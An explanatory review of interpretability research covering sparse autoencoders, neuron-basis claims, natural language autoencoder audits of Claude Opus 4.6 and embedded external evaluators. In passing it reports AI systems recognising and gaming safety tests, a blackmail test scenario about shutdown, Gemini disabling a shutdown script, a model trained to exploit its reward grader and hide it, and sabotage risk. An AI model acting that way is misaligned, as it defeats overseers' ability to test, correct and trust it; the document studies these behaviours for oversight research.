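| NLA for a 1.5B model | Xu | Extension to a smaller model | Neuronpedia's team tried it |

The R-lens has the best record. The work on it identified a weakness in a laboratory's method, proposed a fix that takes little compute, and tested whether the fix affected the model's answers. Within about three months of the original paper, one of that paper's senior authors had helped build the fix into a new tool. This is good evidence that open releases can improve a laboratory's methods, though it would be stronger if Anthropic had reported using the J++ lens to audit Claude.

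The people behind the most influential work were also fairly well connected. The reviewer had the paper before it was public and wanted to try the lens on Gemini, which suggests access to Google's private models. Blank and Bhatia had a mentor through MATS, Ayonrinde had Anthropic's support, and Bakouch had a computing cluster. Those who seem to have worked alone mostly produced tools, small extensions and drafts. Their work may be just as sound, but fewer people have checked it.

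We can't generalize from one release, especially one that got so much attention. The J-lens is also unusually easy to build on because it is a single matrix per layer and takes little compute to fit. A flaw in Gemma Scope's training might be just as important, but fixing it would require retraining the dictionaries.

A fair comparison of the lenses would take few resources. Someone who developed none of them could run the logit lens, J-lens, R-lens and J++ lens on WorkspaceBench, using models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a scoring plan published in advance. The test should include questions unlike those used to set the J++ lens's weights, and a word-frequency baseline for tasks that involve detecting hidden behaviour. Testing the small models would show whether the GPT-2 result came from a coding error or a real limit of the method.

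## Do free dictionaries draw outsiders to the wrong method?

Everyone who improved the Jacobian lens was working on a method that Anthropic had chosen. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise the same issue on a larger scale. Google paid to train two large suites of SAEs and gave both away, so a researcher with little money has a good reason to study whatever those dictionaries can show. If SAEs are a poor way to look inside a model, releasing them for free may have led outsiders to waste a lot of time.

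There are signs that free dictionaries draw outsiders to the wrong method. Nearly half of the 138 SAE studies surveyed by Lamsiyah and colleagues use or compare existing dictionaries, and researchers were still choosing Gemma 2 two years after its release. But the survey covers only SAE studies, so it can't show how many people chose another method. Lack of money doesn't fully explain the choice, because the main alternatives to SAEs, such as probes, are cheaper. A free dictionary is attractive mostly because it is ready to use, often has labels, and comes from a respected laboratory.

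Some researchers had doubts about SAEs early on. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that a model running on an SAE's reconstructions instead of its own activations usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, even with the best SAEs of the time. Most papers reported the rise in loss on a linear scale, which obscured the problem because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 dictionary, mostly agreed. Neel Nanda guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

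### SAEs against simpler methods

The usual rival in steering is the difference in means. A researcher collects activations from texts that have some property, such as being in French, and from texts that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{with}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{without}}$$

If the two averages are (3, 4) and (1, 4), the direction is (2, 0), and adding it to an activation should make the output more French.

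In early 2025, simple methods, including asking for the concept in the prompt, beat Gemma Scope's SAEs on AxBench, Stanford's steering benchmark. A later benchmark, CLaS-Bench, scores how well a method makes Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language while staying relevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the difference in means scored 84.5, while the same calculation with SAE features scored 42.3. They warn that the SAE may not be the only cause, because the two methods had different layers available and got their best results at different ones. This limit on layers is a practical drawback of released dictionaries, which exist only for the layers their makers chose, whereas anyone can subtract averages at any layer.

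The evidence on classification looks more mixed. Some researchers found that SAE features from Gemma classified texts better than the model's own activations did, but their baseline used only the last token's activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested Gemma Scope's SAEs in 2025, they also trained ordinary probes that could draw on every token, and the SAEs' apparent advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the studies differed in other ways, so the weaker baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

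Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results about its own tools in March 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of text, but it mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget things. The team mentions one counterexample, a study in which SAEs were better at spotting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

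In all these tests, the researchers knew what they were looking for and had examples of it. SAEs are trained without such examples, so methods that use the examples unsurprisingly usually do better. The results count against using SAEs to detect or steer a known concept, but they are much weaker evidence about whether SAEs can help find a concept that nobody had thought of.

### Would random directions do as well?

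A more basic doubt is whether SAEs find a model's real features at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), at HSE University in Moscow and several partner institutes, tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first made artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four leading SAE designs explained about two-thirds of the variation but found almost none of the features. One design, BatchTopK, found three of the 3,200.

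The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them, but the researchers had set its limit on active features to 20, the true average. Nobody knows the right limit for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test in which TopK's success rate fell from 98% to 23% when the limit rose from 20 to 50.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as they probably are in real models. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. This is worrying for safety research because a model might rarely use the concepts that matter most, such as a plan to deceive its developers.

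Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B the researchers trained SAEs with one part held at or near its random starting values. One version had fixed feature directions, another had directions that could move only a limited distance, and a third had a fixed encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. If SAEs score well on standard tests by finding real features, fully trained SAEs should score much higher than these versions.

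They didn't, but the tests themselves are noisy. Chanin ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. From the standard deviation *s* of the five scores, one can calculate how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is probably real:

$$\Delta_{\min}=2.78\times\sqrt{2}\times s\approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor 2.78 is the usual 95% multiplier when *s* is estimated from five measurements, and √2 accounts for the noise in both scores. The table applies these thresholds to the results of Korznikov and colleagues.

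| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE | Difference | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well labels predict activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.012 to 0.035 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.004 to 0.075 |

The comparison is rough because Chanin measured the noise on a different SAE and because two of the thresholds depend on the version of the test. But it suggests that full training makes features slightly easier to label. On the other two tests, the differences could be due to chance.

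The random versions were also less random than they sound. Korznikov and colleagues report that the version with limited movement matched the full SAE on labelling. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction that starts at (1, 0) can therefore move to (0.8, 0.6), which raises its similarity with (0, 1) from 0 to 0.6. This means training can move a direction substantially toward a feature it was initially unrelated to. The versions with fixed parts are stricter tests, and they also stayed competitive, though the rest of each SAE could still adapt.

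Other researchers have randomised the model instead of the SAE. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares the results to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. A standard analysis found activity in the fish's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Similarly, SAEs can produce plausible features for a language model with random weights. Such a model still responds consistently to the word "Austin", so an SAE can find an "Austin" feature that comes from the text and not from anything the model has learned.

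### The cost of a noisy benchmark

Unreliable tests are a particular problem for people who design new SAEs. A typical design paper reports a small gain on SAEBench, and other researchers build on the design that scored highest.

Chanin found that some of these gains may mean little. On the Targeted Probe Perturbation test, the Gemma Scope SAE averaged 0.094 at one setting, where the smallest reliable difference was 0.083. At another setting, scores on this test and one other fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On several other measures, a different design scored best in each round of training.

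Small groups are most exposed to this problem because they can rarely afford repeated runs. The most reliable test in Chanin's audit is based on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues and uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the older version. Their study of whether SAEs were useful therefore also gave SAE designers a better benchmark.

### Google DeepMind changes course and releases more dictionaries

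On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks and would instead work on problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had judged them by how well they rebuilt activations from a few features. It now considers this a serious tactical error, because nobody could say how much a lower reconstruction error helped with anything else. It asks researchers to choose a "proxy task", a measurable task where success would be evidence of progress towards the final goal.

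Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on the company's existing alignment tests, but it was much better than earlier models at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat ordinary steering on this task. Nanda and colleagues say that in 2024 they would certainly have predicted that SAEs would help.

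Later that month, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its largest set of dictionaries. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy worked on both the essay and the release. The release is compatible with the team's decision to cut back on SAE research. The team cut back because SAEs didn't seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort, but it still calls them a powerful tool for discovery. It also advises people to try simple methods first, and what counts as simple depends on what they already have. Someone with ready-made cross-layer transcoders, for example, should treat attribution graphs as a standard tool. The release gave many more people access to such transcoders. The practical uses that McDougall and colleagues recommended for the suite also fit the new approach.

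Timing probably also played a part. A suite that large takes a long time to train, so DeepMind had presumably paid for most of it before announcing the change. Keeping the dictionaries private by then would have saved little money.

Even so, outsiders received mixed signals, because the largest free release of SAEs came from a team that had just moved away from them. In their essay, Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more complicated. They think this may help outsiders even more than laboratories, because simple methods usually need less computing. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, they read its written reasoning, which showed confusion about which instruction took priority. After they clarified the prompt, the model always complied.

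A release could encourage this habit by including labelled tasks and the scores of a probe and a difference-in-means direction on each one. Users would then know where the dictionary helps before building a project on it.

The essay drew criticism from opposite sides. One commenter called the disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field's excessive deference to a few admired researchers. If that is right, prestige drew people to SAEs at least as much as free downloads did. Another commenter thought the turn to practical work went too far, because scientists can rarely explain in advance how a major discovery will be useful. DeepMind's team is divided on how much basic research to do. Outsiders with free dictionaries can keep exploring ideas the laboratories have dropped, which is valuable if even a few of those ideas turn out well.

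### Finding what nobody thought to look for

The best argument for SAEs is that they can reveal things nobody was looking for. Nanda and colleagues cite features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. These features also affected whether the model said it didn't know an answer. Many directions can disrupt such a refusal, so a successful edit alone would prove little. The team was impressed because the search that found the features had nothing to do with refusal.

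SAEs have also helped to uncover a hidden goal. One group of researchers fine-tuned a model to have the goal, and other groups tried to find it without being told what it was. This is close to what a safety auditor would have to do. But a small share of the training documents given to the searchers were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful methods amounted to a clever text search. Nanda and colleagues doubt that the same approach would work on a model with a real hidden goal.

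These cases suggest that dictionaries are useful for finding hypotheses, which researchers can then test by building a dataset and using a probe or a steering experiment. This suits outsiders well, because browsing a free dictionary takes an afternoon. The danger is that they stop after browsing and treat a feature's label as the finding.

SAEs can be useful for building systems, too. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe LangSAE, which removes information about a text's language so that a search engine can match documents by meaning. The features don't need to show how the original model works to serve this purpose.

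Anthropic's fellows were also still developing SAEs in 2026. In the June edition of *Circuits Updates*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson called SAEs a valuable tool and presented a version that averages over turns of a conversation.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

The most radical challenge to dictionaries comes from Goodfire, which released two SAEs of its own in 2025. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model that became a standard example of superposition. The circuit seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now thinks they misinterpreted the circuit, because no later neuron reads that combination.

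On this view, most neurons that seem polysemantic started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it responds to unrelated things.

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, which gives the neuron two "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3 32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. The models and tools have changed since then, and Cammarata acknowledges that the new figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

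In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in three ways on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among its expert neurons, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Then they traced what made each neuron fire and which later neurons used its output. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

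For the third test, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a language model used it to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text. The model was right 95% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because random text is easy to rule out. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000 and the description is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, a search through 1,000 passages would usually flag the right one, along with about 50 wrong ones.

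The other results of this test are more convincing. When the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which would be hard to do with bad descriptions.

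### Objections and support

Within weeks, outsiders checked whether the sparsity result held for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so it needed about 4,600 neurons per layer for a single token, far too many for anyone to read.

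The same post also gives a reason to doubt the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues left one group of neurons, the "shared expert", untouched and didn't count it. With that group included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

A particular answer may have a simple explanation even if the model needs thousands of neurons to predict text well. Arora and colleagues traced sparse circuits containing only the neurons that mattered for a given behaviour. The model's total number of active neurons is less important for explaining individual behaviours.

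testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their private model designs. The post also recalls that researchers wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate a model's behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in exactly those situations. The same is true of SAE labels.

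Support came from two Anthropic researchers, one of them a fellow. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in texts that have little in common, both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

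Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests neurons on safety tasks. Selected neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When the target is known, neurons therefore have much the same weakness as SAEs, but unlike SAEs they need no extra training.

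The question also matters commercially. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Tests by people with no stake in the outcome are therefore especially useful. inneratom-ai plans to check the 90% figure next.

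### What would become of the dictionaries?

If Goodfire is right, transcoders would lose the most value, because researchers would no longer need a readable stand-in for the MLPs. Attribution graphs built from neurons would also avoid the transcoders' error nodes.

SAEs for the residual stream and attention outputs would keep more of their value, because those parts of the model have no MLP neurons to read. Existing dictionaries would also remain useful for comparison, since showing that neurons are as good as SAE features requires SAEs to test them against.

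Outsiders could study a new open-weight model the day it came out, without waiting for a company to spend a six-figure sum on a suite. The main cost would then be describing the neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000, so short labels at a twentieth of a cent each would cost about $230. Goodfire's descriptions must cost far more, because its agents run experiments on each neuron. Shared labels and browsers would still save money, so Neuronpedia's 8.6 million neuron pages are a start.

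### Who found the faults?

Much of the evidence against SAEs exists because laboratories released them. AxBench, the sparse probing study and Chanin's audit all tested Gemma Scope, and the first two appeared within about a year of its release. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs, which took about 12 hours each on one graphics card, but they needed open-weight models and free software. Outsiders could not have run the same checks on the private dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

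Free dictionaries also didn't stop people from trying other methods. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) replaces the SAE with a kind of matrix factorisation, partly because SAEs often do badly when researchers test the effects of their features. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) work from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. Their method rotates a neuron's weights until they strongly favour a few words. They work at Tel Aviv University and used Llama 3.1 8B, which has a full set of free dictionaries.

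The laboratories took up SAEs first, and with much more money at stake. Releasing the tools drew outsiders to the same method, but it also brought in the people who showed where it was failing. The releases still had a downside, because a researcher who spends a year finding out that a probe works better could have spent that year using the probe. This mainly affects newcomers, who are the least likely to know about the negative results.

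The next change of direction may be harder for outsiders to follow. Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now spends most of its effort on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new research into how models think at different levels of abstraction.

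One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning, which worked well for DeepMind on the shutdown problem, may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly, and is using interpretability to investigate why its models attacked real computer systems. Outsiders can build such monitors for open-weight models, but they can't test them on the Claude models that caused the concern.

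## What can outsiders still not study?

The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed. Customers send text and receive text, and the activations stay on the company's servers. An outsider would need the model's weights or a service that exposes its internals to read those activations. The companies don't offer either to the public, so outsiders can't study the activations even with more money or skill.

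Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic used NLAs, which turn activations into text, to look for things the model represented internally but didn't write down. Outsiders have had the code for this method since May, but they can't repeat the audit because they don't have the model's weights.

### Suspicions that Claude didn't write down

Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation where it could do harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and the test measures whether Claude blackmails him. If Claude recognises the situation as a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it would do in real use.

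Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 on seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated an NLA description for each one, and had a language model flag the response if even one description showed awareness of being tested. Another grader looked for suspicions Claude wrote out.

The first grader flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of the 16 tests. On seven of those ten, Claude never wrote down a suspicion. Anthropic gives a rate of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. It was 4% for Anthropic's internal coding sessions, but that was only two of 50 sessions, and in both the user was designing evaluations.

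These rates depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If every token had the same independent chance *p* of a positive description, the share of flagged responses would be

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

A rate of 26% implies that *p* is about 0.6%. With the same *p*, reading 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise the rate to 45%. So 26% isn't the probability that Claude thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions.

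NLAs can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, they detected this awareness less often than Claude openly wrote about it. This is partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from a response thousands of tokens long. But the suspicion was missing even from the descriptions of tokens right next to where Claude wrote it.

### Three ways to check the rates

Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers tested whether the rates moved in the expected direction. They also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%.

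The first check was the comparison with real use. For the second, they steered Claude with a direction that represents being tested. Adding it raised the rate on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. For the third, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic, such as by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some differences were small enough to be noise.

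This is good evidence that NLAs detect something related to being tested, but it doesn't show that the suspicion changed what Claude did. jaisood argues in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* that an NLA can name an influence without revealing whether it affected the outcome. To find that out, researchers have to alter the model's awareness of being tested and watch its behaviour, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

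### How much of the audit could an outsider repeat?

If Anthropic sold a service that returned NLA descriptions for any prompt, outsiders could rewrite test prompts and see whether the rate fell. They still couldn't compare the tests with private conversations or do the steering check, which requires changing activations as well as reading them.

Outsiders would have needed even more access for another part of the audit, which relied on both an unfinished model and its private training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. In one case, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before Claude wrote any, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. Claude still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply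 left in the original language, and later found such examples in the training data.

With text alone, outsiders can show Claude a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that Claude may notice clues on a second reading that it missed the first time, and that it may not answer honestly.

Outsiders can practise auditing on open-weight models, but they may need different NLAs from the ones Anthropic released. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor that had an NLA but no access to the training data found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

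The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often named particular quirks but not the motive behind them. Anthropic's released NLA for Gemma 3 27B reads layer 41 of 62, which is also about two-thirds of the way through. The best depth may differ between models, but anyone looking for a hidden motive in Gemma would probably do better to train a second NLA nearer the middle.

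### Do findings on open models apply to closed ones?

Some general mechanisms seem to appear in many models. For example, Anthropic found that Claude links Dallas to Austin in two steps, by way of Texas, and outsiders found the same mechanism in Gemma. Anthropic also found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans rhymes in advance, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same in Opus 4.6 with a different method, the NLA. When Opus 4.6 read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before the model began the next line.

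To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits to the rest of the description. They converted both versions back into activations and steered Claude with the difference. With strong enough steering, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". However, the steering worked only about half the time. Both models are also Claude models, so the result is weak evidence about other companies' models.

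Other findings have transferred less well. The evidence for two-step reasoning was weaker in Qwen than in Claude, and the Jacobian lens did badly in one test on GPT-2. Andy Xu's NLA for a small Qwen model revealed no rhyme planning. The model may be too small to plan, or the NLA may be too weak to show it. Either way, a small model is a risky substitute for Claude.

In most of these examples, a laboratory found something in its own model and then other people looked for it in an open one. Outsiders need to know whether what they find in open models also holds in private ones, and only the laboratories can test that. A laboratory could regularly test a few outside findings on its private models and publish the results, including the failures. This would reveal very little about the models' design.

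The capability gap between open and closed models is fairly small. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The average gap on its capability index was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private benchmarks are probably a better guide, because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. The gap could widen. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may gain an advantage by training directly on user feedback.

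Open-weight models would have caught up with Opus 4.6 by June 2026 if they lag by four months, or would be catching up now if they lag by ten. Outsiders can therefore study models of roughly that capability, though often without ready-made dictionaries. Google's largest suite of these is for Gemma 3 and is already a year old.

Another model can match Opus 4.6 on benchmarks without having the same faults. Opus 4.6's habit of answering in Russian came from particular mistakes in its training data, which researchers could not have found by studying Qwen. Open-weight models are good for developing methods and studying general mechanisms, but finding out whether a particular closed model is safe requires examining that model.

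### Fellows and embedded assessors

Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open-weight models, so a laboratory fellowship is a limited way for outsiders to study closed ones. They often publish their work, as they did with circuit-tracer, and research on public models contains little that a company would need to redact. A fellow's method can still be applied to a closed model, as NLAs were to Opus 4.6.

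Companies have recently begun letting outside assessors examine private models. Apollo Research studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model are not enough, because some of the worst failures could happen while a company uses a model internally, long before release. It also lists models' awareness of being tested as a limit of such tests.

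In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a six-person team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team received company equipment and office space. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and the non-profit research laboratory Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

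| Assessor | Access | Who publishes | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR, with no Anthropic veto | Anthropic can redact narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training checkpoints and training data | Apollo, in two reports | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
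| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Goodfire, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and their raw written reasoning | Transluce | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

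Goodfire's agreement is the only one of the five that is explicitly about interpretability, and the least focused on informing the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the agreement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Descriptions of the other four emphasise checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring. Someone with a checkpoint could in principle read its activations, and METR's access to Anthropic's internal tools might allow this too. None of these agreements helps an academic or hobbyist who wants to try a new lens on a closed model.

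OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the company's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its six-week pilot is not comparable to such access. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment for the work and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

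Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that they can publicly explain the limits of their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

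### How much can redactions hide?

Two METR reports on Anthropic show that the effect of redactions can vary greatly. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developers' work. METR saw the unredacted version and counted five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. It concluded that publishing the redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

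The redactions mattered far more in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. It could redact any non-public information from METR's report, which is much broader than the categories it had announced in October. It is unclear why the terms differed.

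METR could at least disclose how much was missing and describe some of it. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers can't tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a basic problem with relying on private assessments. Inspectors can check banks against settled accounting rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Until such methods exist, Cotra argues, researchers need public evidence to debate. The awareness rates for Opus 4.6, for example, depend on a grader that was difficult to design and on an arbitrary choice of 50 tokens, so it would be useful for people outside Anthropic to try other choices.

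### What could laboratories share without the weights?

Laboratories have good reasons not to release their best models' weights. They can't take the weights back if people misuse them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The weights are also a company's main product. Anthropic also says that some details of its training and computing are commercially sensitive.

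Giving secrets to assessors has risks too, because each organisation that holds them is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Assessors can reduce this risk by working on the laboratory's own premises and computers, which can also benefit the laboratory. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

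Most of the objections to releasing weights are weaker against a service that runs outsiders' experiments on a closed model. NDIF already runs such experiments on open-weight models. But a service for closed models would have to restrict what it returns, because raw activations can reveal weights. A model scores each possible next word by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in its final activation. If the activation (1, 0) gives a word a score of 3 and (1, 1) gives it 5, the two weights must be 3 and 2. If each activation has 5,376 numbers, then 5,376 suitable activations and their scores would reveal every weight in this last step, apart from rounding errors. A few thousand words of text could supply that many activations.

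NLA descriptions, feature labels or the scores of a simple probe would reveal much less. To replicate the Opus 4.6 study, an outsider would need 50 descriptions per response, or about 25,000 tokens of generated text. The laboratory could charge for this text as it does for other output, and limit the number of requests. It would probably have to restrict steering to approved researchers working on its premises, because steering can also weaken a model's refusals.

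An older model such as Claude Haiku 3.5 would be a sensible place to start. Anthropic has published more about its internals than about those of most of its other models, so outsiders would have many results to check. Free models overtook it long ago, so exposing its internals would add little risk of misuse. Anthropic would mainly have to decide whether the commercial secrets in an old model are worth more than independent checks of its research.

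## Do the releases help misuse or speed up AI development?

Open releases could do harm in two ways. One is capability spillover, where developers use safety research to make AI systems more powerful. The other is misuse, where someone uses a tool to get harmful help from a model. Spillover can happen without bad intentions. It worries people who expect AI to become dangerous before anyone knows how to control it, because faster progress would leave less time for alignment research.

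### The publication debate of 2023

Two papers on new model designs credited Anthropic's interpretability research, giving people a specific reason to worry that such research could speed up AI development. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan responded with *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They thought interpretability could help developers directly if more readable networks also performed better. It could also give developers ideas for new designs, or speed up routine work by showing whether a model had learned a particular concept in training. At the time, they knew of no direct improvements, and those two papers were the only cases they knew of in which developers had borrowed ideas from interpretability.

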